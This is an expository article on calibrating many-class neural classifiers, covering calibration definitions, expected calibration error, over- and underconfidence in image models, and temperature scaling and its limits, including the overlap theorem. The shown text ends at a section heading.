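# Calibrating neural classifiers with many classes, and what selective classification reveals

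## What calibrated confidence means when there are many classes

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. A neural classifier also attaches a probability to its choice. A hospital might send every scan with a probability below 90% to a radiologist and accept the classifier's answer for the rest. This plan works only if predictions made at 90% are right about 90% of the time. Calibration is this agreement between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, explain the idea with a meteorologist who announces a 70% chance of rain on many different days. The figure can't be checked for a single day, but it should have rained on about 70% of those days.

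With two classes, there is only one probability to check, because the two must sum to one. With K classes, the network produces K probabilities for every input, and it is no longer obvious which of them must match which frequencies.

### From raw scores to a confidence

The last layer of the network computes one raw score per class. These K scores, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

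$$f_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the K results sum to one. The prediction, $\hat y$, is the class with the largest probability, and the confidence, $\hat p$, is that probability.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and fox, and outputs logits of 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier predicts "cat" with 84% confidence. Logits of 13, 11 and 10 would give the same result, because only the differences between logits matter.

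If the list grows to 1,000 classes and each new class has a logit of 0, like the fox, the sum rises to about 1,021 and the probability of "cat" drops to 2%, although the first three logits haven't changed. The logit for "cat" would have to rise from 3 to about 8.6 to bring its probability back to 84%. In a classifier with many classes, confidence therefore depends on the combined probability of hundreds of classes that are each very unlikely.

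A network's outputs can sum to one without matching observed frequencies, but there is some reason to expect a trained network to be calibrated. The usual training losses are proper scores, which means that reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss. As Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a model that minimized such a loss with unlimited data would be perfectly calibrated. This guarantee does not hold for real networks, which fit a finite training set too closely or cannot represent the true probabilities.

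### Three notions of calibration

The weakest of the common definitions looks at the confidence alone. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. This is confidence calibration:

$$P(Y=\hat y \mid \hat p=p)=p \quad\text{for every } p$$

Here $Y$ is the true class. Class-wise calibration makes a separate demand for each class. Among all inputs to which the network gives class $k$ a probability of $p$, whether or not $k$ is the prediction, a fraction $p$ must belong to class $k$:

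$$P(Y=k \mid f_k(X)=p)=p \quad\text{for every } k \text{ and } p$$

Full calibration concerns the whole vector of K probabilities at once. Among the inputs that receive the vector $q$, each class must occur as often as its entry in $q$:

$$P(Y=k \mid f(X)=q)=q_k \quad\text{for every } k \text{ and } q$$

Full calibration implies the other two. Confidence calibration implies neither of the others, as a small example adapted from Gupta and Ramdas shows. Suppose there are three classes and two equally common kinds of input.

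| Input | Predicted probabilities for classes 1, 2, 3 | True frequencies of classes 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
| b | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.0, 1.0, 0.0 |

The classifier predicts class 1 for input a and class 2 for input b, always with confidence 0.6. It is right 20% of the time on a and 100% of the time on b, which averages to 60%, so confidence calibration holds exactly. Class-wise calibration fails because class 1 receives a probability of 0.6 only on a, where it occurs 20% of the time. Class 3 does satisfy the class-wise condition, since it gets 0.2 on both inputs and occurs 40% of the time on a and never on b, which averages to 20%. Full calibration also fails, because the classifier outputs the vector (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) only on a, where none of the class frequencies match it.

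Gupta and Ramdas found a similar case in practice with a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. For predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence and overall accuracy were nearly equal, at about 0.545. Within that group, however, the network was right about 20% of the time when it predicted one class and about 90% of the time when it predicted another. Gupta and Ramdas therefore propose a stricter rule, top-label calibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy separately for each predicted class. Minderer and colleagues use the same term for plain confidence calibration.

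Researchers disagree about whether confidence calibration, the weakest notion, is good enough. Gupta and Ramdas argue that a patient who hears "disease D, 60%" wants to know how often people given that same message have disease D, while confidence calibration only gives an average over all diseases. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), a study of the correction methods that later sections take up, defends the weaker notion, arguing that many applications need only the probability that the prediction is right. Both positions are reasonable, but for different decisions. A correct average is enough for a rule that withholds every doubtful answer, whatever the class, but a rule that sends patients to surgery on one particular diagnosis needs probabilities that are calibrated for that diagnosis.

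People also use the weaker notion because it is more feasible. Checking full calibration requires many inputs that received nearly the same vector, and these are harder to find with more classes because the vectors spread out over more dimensions. Gupta and Ramdas regard full calibration as infeasible to achieve or verify once K reaches even 4 or 5. The weaker notion uses only the confidence, which is one number between 0 and 1 however many classes there are.

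### Measuring the gap

The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into B bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. A reliability diagram shows the same comparison by plotting accuracy against confidence. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal.

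In this example, a classifier makes ten predictions, which we group by confidence into bins of width 0.2. Four predictions have confidences of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.87, and all but the one at 0.90 are correct. Three have confidences of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, and all are correct. The last three have confidences of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, and only the one at 0.55 is correct. The two lowest bins are empty.

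| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 4 | 0.910 | 0.750 | 0.160 | 0.064 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 3 | 0.700 | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.090 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.050 |

The last column sums to 0.204, so the ECE is 20.4%. Ten predictions are far too few for a trustworthy estimate. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and would be 2.4% if all ten predictions were in a single bin.

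The model in this example is overconfident in the top bin and underconfident in the middle bin, which also shows why one word rarely describes how a model errs. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) note in *CalArena*, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 calibration experiments, that miscalibration can be complex, with errors in more than one direction.

### From overconfident to underconfident image classifiers

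A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident in the opposite case. The ECE does not distinguish the two because it uses the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2023) keeps the sign of each gap instead. In the worked example, the signed terms are +6.4, −9.0 and +5.0 points. They sum to +2.4 points, the difference between average confidence (72.4%) and accuracy (70%), so by this measure the ten predictions are slightly overconfident overall.

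An overconfident model lets mistakes through unchecked, while an underconfident one, as Ao and colleagues stress, sends correct answers to human reviewers unnecessarily.

For several years researchers worried almost entirely about overconfidence. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the newer network was more accurate but its confidence was far too high. The ECE grew as they made networks deeper or wider, and it was also higher with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not claim to have shown causes, but they suggested that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. In one of their training runs, test error fell from 29%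 to 27% while the loss on test data got worse, so the network became more accurate as its probabilities became less reliable.

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the earlier trend for more accurate networks to be worse calibrated had largely disappeared. Some of the most accurate families, including the Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, were also among the best calibrated.

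Later work found many models on the other side of the line. Ao and colleagues reported negative signed scores, meaning underconfidence, for most of the recent ImageNet models they tried. The ECE was 8.7% for the Swin Transformer and 17.4% for ConvMixer, against 4.0% for an overconfident ResNet-34. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* lists accuracy and average confidence before any correction, and some of the differences are very large:

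| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 69.8% | 72.0% | +2.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 80.8% | 39.7% | −41.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | 84.0% | 65.3% | −18.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 81.0% | 75.5% | −5.5 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 88.6% | 89.0% | +0.4 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 75.0% | 82.8% | +7.8 |

The ResNet-50 is right four times in five, but its average confidence is 40%. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three current-generation ImageNet models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are also underconfident. Their ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, while a less accurate ViT (81.8%) had an ECE of 3.8%. Higher accuracy came with worse calibration, as in 2017, but this time because the confidence was too low.

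The cause is not yet known. Hekler and colleagues name architecture, pretraining data and training methods as candidates but could not separate their effects. In the table, ResNet-18 is slightly overconfident and ResNet-50 is extremely underconfident, although they belong to the same architectural family. Depth alone seems unlikely to explain a 43-point difference, and training methods seem a more likely cause. One such method is mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. In *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025), confidence dropped rapidly and the models became underconfident as the mixup parameter grew. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) also provides evidence against architecture as the cause. With both ConvNeXt and ViT architectures, models trained on labelled images were slightly underconfident,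 while CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, were overconfident.

These studies mostly took their ImageNet models from two public libraries, timm and torchvision, so they may partly be measuring the same training recipes repeatedly. The pattern also does not extend to every classifier. The CIFAR-100 network in the table is overconfident, and so are the text models in the same study. For example, a RoBERTa model that sorted questions into ten topics was right 72.4% of the time with an average confidence of 91.9%. Hekler and colleagues found that the ImageNet results did not carry over to four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks of both generations were better calibrated than transformers. Correcting a classifier therefore requires first measuring whether it is overconfident or underconfident.

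### Correcting a frozen model

Post-hoc calibration leaves the trained network $f$ unchanged and adds a much simpler function $g$ that maps the network's outputs to better probabilities. For a new input $x$, the system reports $g(f(x))$. The best-known version is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number before the softmax.

Fitting $g$ requires a calibration set of labelled examples that the network did not see in training. A large network gets nearly all of its training examples right, so 99% confidence would look justified on them even if the network is right only 80% of the time on new images when it is that confident.

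One could instead train the network to be calibrated. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* argues against this because such methods take more development time, often reduce accuracy, and do not suit large pretrained models that a user has only downloaded. A post-hoc correction takes little compute by comparison. On one graphics processor, computing the logits of the ImageNet calibration images for a ResNet-50 took 141 seconds, and fitting the temperature took another 215. Berta and colleagues add that $g$ needs only the network's outputs, so the method works even when the model's internals are inaccessible.

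Temperature scaling cut the ECE of Hekler and colleagues' ConvNeXt from 9.4% to 1.6%, and that of their ViT from 3.8% to 2.1%. But $g$ can only use the information in its input. In the three-class example above, a function that takes only the confidence receives 0.6 for both kinds of input and has to treat them alike. A function that takes the whole vector could tell them apart and correct each one, but there is more to learn, so fitting it requires more data.

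The calibration set must also resemble later inputs. Hekler and colleagues fitted corrections on clean ImageNet photographs and applied them to versions corrupted by noise, blur or fog. For the EVA model, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 points at the second-highest level of corruption and by 3.4 points at the highest. Corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, and the uncorrected model's underconfidence had partly offset this.

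Four image datasets recur in this literature. The sizes below are those in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*.

| Dataset | Classes (K) | Calibration images | Average per class | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 500 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5,000 | 50 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 25,000 | 25 | 25,000 |
| ImageNet-21K | 10,450 | 261,250 | 25 | 261,250 |

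Despite its name, ImageNet-21K has 10,450 classes in the version used there, winter21. The column of averages matters most for what follows. A method that fits one number to the whole calibration set has thousands of examples in every row, but one that fits something separately for each class has 500 examples per class on CIFAR-10 and 25 on ImageNet. Other studies use even fewer. Minderer and colleagues set aside a fifth of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images for calibration, or ten per class, and Hekler and colleagues set aside a tenth, or five per class.

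### Using confidence to withhold answers

In selective classification, the system answers when its confidence $\hat p$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, $P(\hat p>\theta)$, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers, $P(\hat y\neq Y\mid \hat p>\theta)$. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if more confident predictions are more often correct, also lowers the risk. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, give the example of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that is about 95% accurate when it answers everything and has a selective risk of about 0.5% at 80% coverage. On 10,000 test images, that means about 500 errors at full coverage and roughly 40 errors among 8,000 answers at 80% coverage. About 1,540 of the 2,000 withheld predictions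 were correct.

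## How temperature scaling works and what it leaves uncorrected

In temperature scaling, the positive number that divides the logits is called the temperature, T, and the probabilities become:

$$f_k(x;T)=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 shrinks the differences between the logits and spreads the probability more evenly across the classes, while a temperature below 1 does the opposite. In the cat, dog and fox example, the 84% confidence in "cat" falls to 63% at T = 2 and rises to 98% at T = 0.5. As T grows without limit, every class approaches a probability of 1/K, and as T approaches 0, the confidence approaches 100%.

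Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling the standard correction for neural networks in 2017. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same single parameter to test whether a two-class model's probabilities were calibrated. The name comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability of each state of a system at a given temperature.

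Temperature scaling also works when a model returns only probabilities, not logits. Raising the probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one gives the same result as dividing the logits by T. Rounding could in principle make this less accurate for very confident predictions, but Berta and colleagues tried both methods on image classifiers and never found that using probabilities was significantly worse.

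Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro also prove a converse. If a correction multiplies the logits by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed number for each class, and it never changes the top class for any logits, then it produces the same probabilities as temperature scaling with some T. A more flexible method must therefore either risk changing predictions or use a nonlinear function.

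Changing the temperature T also moves confidence in the same direction on every input (down if T rises, up if T falls), except where all the logits are equal. So no single T can correct a network that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others.

### Fitting the temperature

The usual way to choose T is to minimize the log loss on the calibration set, which is the average of $-\log f_y(x;T)$, where $y$ is the true class. The calculation is simpler with $\beta=1/T$. For one example, the loss and its slope are:

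$$\ell(\beta)=\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\beta z_j}-\beta z_y,\qquad \ell'(\beta)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_k z_k-z_y$$

The slope of the loss with respect to $\beta$ is the average logit, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus the logit of the true class. The second derivative is the variance of the logits under those probabilities. A variance can't be negative, so the loss is convex in $\beta$, and every local minimum is a global one. As a function of T, the loss levels off towards $\log K$ at high temperatures and is no longer convex, but the minimum is the same. Guo and colleagues found it in about ten steps of a standard optimizer.

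The minimum exists only if the calibration set contains at least one wrong prediction. Otherwise, as Mattei and Loureiro show, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, and the fitted model would be 100% confident in every prediction. This can happen by chance when the calibration set is small. For example, a classifier with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance of making no errors on 20 examples. One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1, but then an underconfident network, such as the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, could not be corrected. Another is to smooth the labels slightly, so that no example counts as completely certain.

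At the best T, the log loss on the calibration set equals the log loss expected under the model's own probabilities. This is a kind of calibration, but it doesn't require confidence to match accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative from 2023, expectation consistency, which chooses T so that average confidence equals accuracy. It generally performed about as well as minimizing log loss, and better on some synthetic problems.

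### How the number of classes enters

Suppose the top logit is 10 and all the others are 0. The confidence is then

$$\hat p=\frac{e^{10/T}}{e^{10/T}+K-1}$$

| Temperature | K = 10 | K = 1,000 | K = 10,450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.9996 | 0.957 | 0.678 |
| T = 2 | 0.943 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

At T = 1, the top class contributes 22,026 to the sum in the denominator, and each other class contributes 1. Doubling the temperature reduces the top class's contribution to its square root, 148, and leaves the others at 1. The top class's 148 is still far more than the other classes' total of 9 when there are 10 classes, but less than their total of 999 when there are 1,000.

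The temperature therefore has to be set more precisely when there are many classes. If the network is right 80% of the time on inputs like these, the correct temperature is 2.79 with 10 classes and 1.21 with 1,000. Setting it 10% too high lowers the confidence from 80% to 74% with 10 classes and to 65% with 1,000.

The effect also depends on how each input's remaining probability is distributed. Suppose two inputs among 1,000 classes both have a confidence of 60%, but the first has the remaining 40% on one other class while the second has it spread equally over the other 999. At T = 2, the first confidence falls to 55% and the second to 4%. Changing the temperature can therefore change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, which matters for abstention.

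The example shows only what the formula does to fixed logits. Real logits are not all zero below the top one, and a network trained on 1,000 classes can learn larger gaps between its logits to compensate for the additional classes, so the example does not predict how large a trained network's calibration error will be.

### Where log loss and calibration error part

The log loss of an example depends only on the probability of the true class. When the prediction is correct, that probability is the confidence, so lowering the loss raises the confidence directly. When the prediction is wrong, the confidence is the probability of another class. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* points out that log loss lowers this confidence only indirectly, because the probabilities must sum to one.

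With many classes, log loss can fall when a network becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives a logit of 8 to the class it predicts, 7.5 to the true class and 0 to the other 998. At T = 1, the wrong prediction has a probability of 51.5%, the true class 31.2% and the rest 17.2% in total. At T = 0.8, the figures are 63.3%, 33.9% and 2.9%. The true class gains a little probability from the unlikely classes, so log loss falls from 1.16 to 1.08, but the wrong prediction gains much more. A loss based only on whether the prediction was correct would penalize this added confidence.

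The temperature that minimizes log loss can also give a higher ECE than leaving the logits unscaled. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes receives equal numbers of sharp and blurred photographs. Its top logit is 12 on sharp photographs, where it is right 90% of the time, and 8 on blurred ones, where it is right 70% of the time. All other logits are 0, and when the prediction is wrong, each of the other 999 classes is equally likely to be the true one.

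| How T is chosen | T | Confidence, sharp (90% correct) | Confidence, blurred (70% correct) | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.00 | 99.4% | 74.9% | 87.1% | 7.1% |
| Lowest log loss | 1.11 | 98.1% | 57.9% | 78.0% | 10.1% |
| Average confidence equals accuracy | 1.08 | 98.5% | 61.5% | 80.0% | 8.5% |
| Lowest ECE | 1.03 | 99.1% | 70.0% | 84.6% | 4.6% |

The network starts out overconfident on both sharp and blurred photographs. Minimizing log loss raises the temperature to 1.11 and reduces the loss from 1.95 to 1.91, but the network becomes strongly underconfident on the blurred photographs and the ECE rises from 7.1% to 10.1%. This happens because, by the slope formula, the gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel out at the minimum after each is multiplied by its top logit. Confidence is 8.1 points too high on the sharp photographs, where the top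 logit is 12, and 12.1 points too low on the blurred ones, where it is 8, so the two products offset each other. The ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so the two gaps add up instead of canceling.

In this example, the sharp photographs need a temperature of 1.32 and the blurred ones need 1.03, so no single temperature brings the ECE below 4.6%. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) proves a related limit: when classes overlap, certain networks stay miscalibrated even if the temperature is chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities.

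The best temperature for a trained network can also depend on the measure. *Decoupling of neural network calibration measures* (2024) tried temperatures from 0.1 to 10 on one classifier and found the lowest log loss at T = 0.6, but the lowest ECE at T = 0.4. The Brier score, which is based on squared errors, was also lowest at 0.4. Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scores, so if some temperature had produced the true probabilities, both would have been lowest at that temperature, apart from sampling error. The different minima suggest that no single temperature was right for this classifier.

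### Results from 10 to 10,450 classes

*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* measured the ECE before and after temperature scaling on four image datasets, averaged over five random splits into calibration and test images. The table shows six of the results. The first four are averages over several related models.

| Dataset | K | Models | ECE before | ECE after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
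| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Convolutional networks | 1.77% | 1.20% | −32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | Convolutional networks | 6.04% | 4.65% | −23% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | ResNets | 15.26% | 2.65% | −83% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | ViTs | 4.40% | 4.09% | −7% |
| ImageNet-21K | 10,450 | MobileNetV3 | 12.34% | 8.69% | −30% |
| ImageNet-21K | 10,450 | ViT-B/16 | 6.27% | 8.92% | +42% |

Temperature scaling made the ImageNet-21K ViT's calibration worse. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because the ECE varied by less than 0.1 points between splits and the study used 261,250 images to fit the temperature, a single number. In the same study, temperature scaling also raised the ECE of ViT-L/32 on ImageNet from 4.27% to 5.00% and, in a separate comparison, that of another ViT from 1.14% to 1.46%.

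The large improvement for the ResNets comes mostly from one model. The very underconfident ResNet-50's calibration error fell from 41.15% to 3.25%, while the other three averaged 6.6% before scaling and 2.5% after. The percentage change therefore depends heavily on how poorly calibrated the model was before scaling. ViT-B/16 on ImageNet started at 5.61%, far below ResNet-50, but ended slightly above it at 3.80%. In both cases, temperature scaling removed most of the general shift towards low confidence but left errors of a few percentage points.

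The remaining calibration errors on ImageNet tend to be in the opposite direction from the original ones. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 were underconfident before temperature scaling and slightly overconfident after it. In the worked example, minimizing log loss also overcorrected, moving the average confidence from above the accuracy to below it.

### Do more classes cause the failure?

The two ImageNet-21K models have the highest remaining errors of the six rows in the results table, but we can't conclude from this that temperature scaling fails because there are too many classes. The rows also differ in their images, model architecture, training, accuracy, and calibration set size, which ranges from 5,000 to 261,250 images.

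Of these differences, the size of the calibration set is the least likely to matter. More data should help if the fitted temperature is inaccurate, but temperature scaling did not improve with more calibration images for a ResNet-101 on ImageNet. The next table lists some results that don't fit the simple explanation.

| K | Model and data | ECE before | ECE after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
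| 3 | RoBERTa, sentiment of sentences (DynaSent) | 16.12% | 12.07% | *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* |
| 10 | RoBERTa, topics of questions (Yahoo Answers) | 19.59% | 12.39% | *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* |
| 20 | Small text network, news articles (20 News) | 8.02% | 4.11% | Guo and colleagues |
| 200 | ResNet-50, bird species | 9.19% | 1.85% | Guo and colleagues |
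| 1,000 | ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% | Guo and colleagues |

The highest remaining error in the table is for a task with ten classes, and the second highest is for one with three. Two of the lowest are for tasks with 200 and 1,000 classes. The number of classes alone therefore doesn't determine how well temperature scaling works, though these counterexamples are hand-picked and don't show that it has no effect.

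The remaining error also varies when K stays fixed. Minderer and colleagues tested the BiT family of large ResNets on ImageNet, where the remaining error was 1.85% for a smaller model and 2.72% for a larger one. The smaller model's error stayed between 1.82% and 1.85% as the training set grew from 1.3 million to 300 million images.

CLIP models allow a fairer comparison across different numbers of classes, because they can take a new list of classes, given as written descriptions, without retraining. After temperature scaling, the same three CLIP models had an average ECE of 0.78% on CIFAR-10, 2.54% on CIFAR-100 and 1.89% on ImageNet. ECE therefore rose from 10 to 100 classes but fell from 100 to 1,000. The images and the accuracy also differed between datasets, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of classes either.

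None of these studies varies K alone. Berta and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into animals and machines, but they did so to create two-class tasks for their benchmark. A direct test could keep the same images and network, merge ImageNet's classes into fewer groups, add up the probabilities within each group and fit a new temperature for each grouping. Accuracy would still rise, because confusing two classes in the same group would no longer count as an error. Merging classes at random should limit this increase, since networks mostly confuse similar classes.

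Until someone runs such a test, the number of classes is only a plausible contributor to the error on ImageNet-21K. It is plausible because a long list of unlikely classes makes the softmax confidence more sensitive to T and can make inputs with equal confidence respond very differently to the same change in T. The evidence does not establish how much of the error comes from this.

### Letting the temperature vary

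If different inputs need different temperatures, one repair is to replace the fixed number with a function of the input:

$$f_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k/T(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j/T(x)}}$$

All K logits of an input still share one temperature, so the predicted class doesn't change. In the example with sharp and blurred photographs, a function that assigned a temperature of 1.32 to the sharp ones and 1.03 to the blurred ones would remove all the calibration error. Such a function is hard to learn from the calibration set.

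A simple version uses a separate temperature for each predicted class. *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (2020) fits the temperature for "cat", for example, only on the calibration examples that the network labelled "cat". On ImageNet, this leaves an average of 25 calibration images per temperature. The paper's analysis requires a calibration set that grows in proportion to K when the temperatures can differ freely. In the experiments in *Decoupling of neural network calibration measures*, the best temperature varied more from class to class among the rarer classes, probably in part because of noise from having few examples.

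Other methods train a small neural network to output a temperature for each input, so two inputs with the same predicted class can have different temperatures. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* discusses one such method from 2024, which trains its small network with a loss based on whether the prediction was correct. Its ECE on ImageNet was 2.22%. With a single temperature, the ImageNet model families discussed there had ECEs between 1.89% and 4.09%, so the added flexibility has no obvious advantage here, although the two sets of results come from different models. The method also requires several passes through the network for each image and involves more design choices than fitting a single temperature.

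Ensemble temperature scaling (ETS), which Zhang, Kailkhura and Han proposed in 2020, keeps a single temperature but mixes the scaled probabilities with two other sets of probabilities:

$$f_k^{\text{ETS}}(x)=w_1 f_k(x;T)+w_2 f_k(x;1)+w_3\frac{1}{K}$$

The weights are nonnegative and sum to one. The first term is ordinary temperature scaling, the second is the uncorrected output, and the third gives every class the same probability. The second term corresponds to a temperature of 1 and the third to an infinite temperature, so this is a mixture of three temperatures. The first two terms keep the classes in the same order and the third treats them equally, so the predicted class stays the same as long as $w_3$ is below 1.

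When K is large, the third term limits the confidence while adding very little to the probability of each class. With 1,000 classes and $w_3=0.10$, it adds only 0.01 percentage points per class and keeps the confidence from rising above about 90%. ETS can therefore lower the highest confidences without lowering moderate ones much further, which a single temperature can't do.

In the photograph example, a temperature of 0.98 with weights of 0.90, 0 and 0.10 gives confidences of about 90% on sharp photographs and 70% on blurred ones, leaving almost no calibration error. Fitting ETS by log loss would give nearly the same confidences, because they match the true frequencies. The example is easy for ETS because it has only two kinds of input to correct and ETS has three adjustable numbers (T and two of the weights). Real inputs vary in many more ways. Even with 10,450 classes, ETS has only three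 numbers to fit, so it needs little more calibration data than temperature scaling. Berta and colleagues included ETS in their benchmark, where its rank depends on the measure used.

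## Why one temperature cannot fit overlapping classes

Two classes overlap when the same input can belong to either of them. For example, a photograph of an animal from behind may not contain enough detail to tell whether it is a wolf or a husky. A fully calibrated network would give each of the two classes about 50% on such a photograph, and nearly 100% to "husky" on a clear photograph of a husky. If the network's predictions for both photographs have the same confidence before scaling, no single temperature can produce both results.

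### Clear and ambiguous photographs

Suppose a network sorts photographs into K classes, and its top logit exceeds each of the others by a fixed amount that is the same for every photograph. Half the photographs are clear, and the network always classifies them correctly. Each of the rest is equally likely to belong to the predicted class or to one other class. Because the gap between logits never changes, any given temperature assigns the same confidence $p$ to the predicted class on every photograph and splits the remaining $1-p$ equally among the other K − 1 classes.

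The predicted class is the true one on all the clear photographs and half the ambiguous ones, or three quarters of the total. The average log loss is therefore:

$$L(p)=-\tfrac34\log p-\tfrac14\log\frac{1-p}{K-1}$$

The loss is lowest at a confidence of $p=0.75$, whatever $K$ is. The accuracy is also 75%, so the ECE is zero. But the confidence should be 100% on the clear photographs and 50% on the ambiguous ones. Because both kinds get the same confidence, it is useless for deciding when to abstain.

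The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the error that the ECE misses. It compares the true probabilities $\pi_k$ with the predicted ones $q_k$:

$$d_{\text{KL}}(\pi,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\log\frac{\pi_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. On an ambiguous photograph it equals $\tfrac12\log\frac{4(K-1)}{3}$, which grows with the number of classes:

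| K | Probability given to the true alternative | Divergence on ambiguous photographs | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.14 nats | 0% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 1.24 nats | 0% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 2.44 nats | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.025% | 3.60 nats | 0% |

With two classes, the remaining 25% all goes to the true alternative, but with 1,000 classes it is spread across the alternative and 998 classes that are certainly wrong. On the clear photographs, the divergence is 0.29 nats for every K.

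### The overlap theorem

Muthu Chidambaram and Rong Ge proved a general version of this failure in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*. In their simplest case, each input is one number and the classes come in pairs. Inputs from each class are spread evenly over an interval of length 1, and the second interval of a pair starts a distance $\alpha$ to the right of the first, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The intervals therefore overlap over a length of $1-\alpha$, where the two classes are equally likely.

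The full theorem holds for inputs of any dimension. It requires the classes to be roughly equally common, and a fixed share of them to overlap with a few others. Outside the overlaps, the classes can have any shape.

The theorem also makes two assumptions about the trained network. First, on every training example, the logit of the labelled class exceeds all the others by more than $\log K$, which alone guarantees a confidence above 50%. The other logits also stay within a constant distance of each other, so no wrong class stands out much from the rest. Second, for many training examples in the overlaps, the logit of the labelled class barely changes within a small neighbourhood of the example.

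Chidambaram and Ge then choose the temperature $T^*$ that gives the lowest average divergence, using the true probabilities themselves. No real calibration set could lead to a better choice by this measure. Even so, with high probability over the draw of a large training set, every network that meets the assumptions satisfies:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[d_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid X),\,f(X;T^*)\bigr)\bigr]\;\ge\;c\,\Bigl(1-\alpha-\frac1K\Bigr)\log K$$

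The constant $c$ is positive and does not depend on K, but the theorem does not give its value. For a fixed amount of overlap, the error grows at least in proportion to $\log K$. The bound goes to zero as the overlap goes to zero.

Giving every class a probability of 1/K also gives a divergence that grows like $\log K$, so Chidambaram and Ge call the scaled network asymptotically no better than random. This comparison covers only the rate of growth. In the photograph example with 1,000 classes, the average divergence over clear and ambiguous photographs is 1.94 nats, while equal probabilities would give 6.56. The theorem also sets no lower limit on the ECE, which is zero in that example.

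### Why no temperature helps

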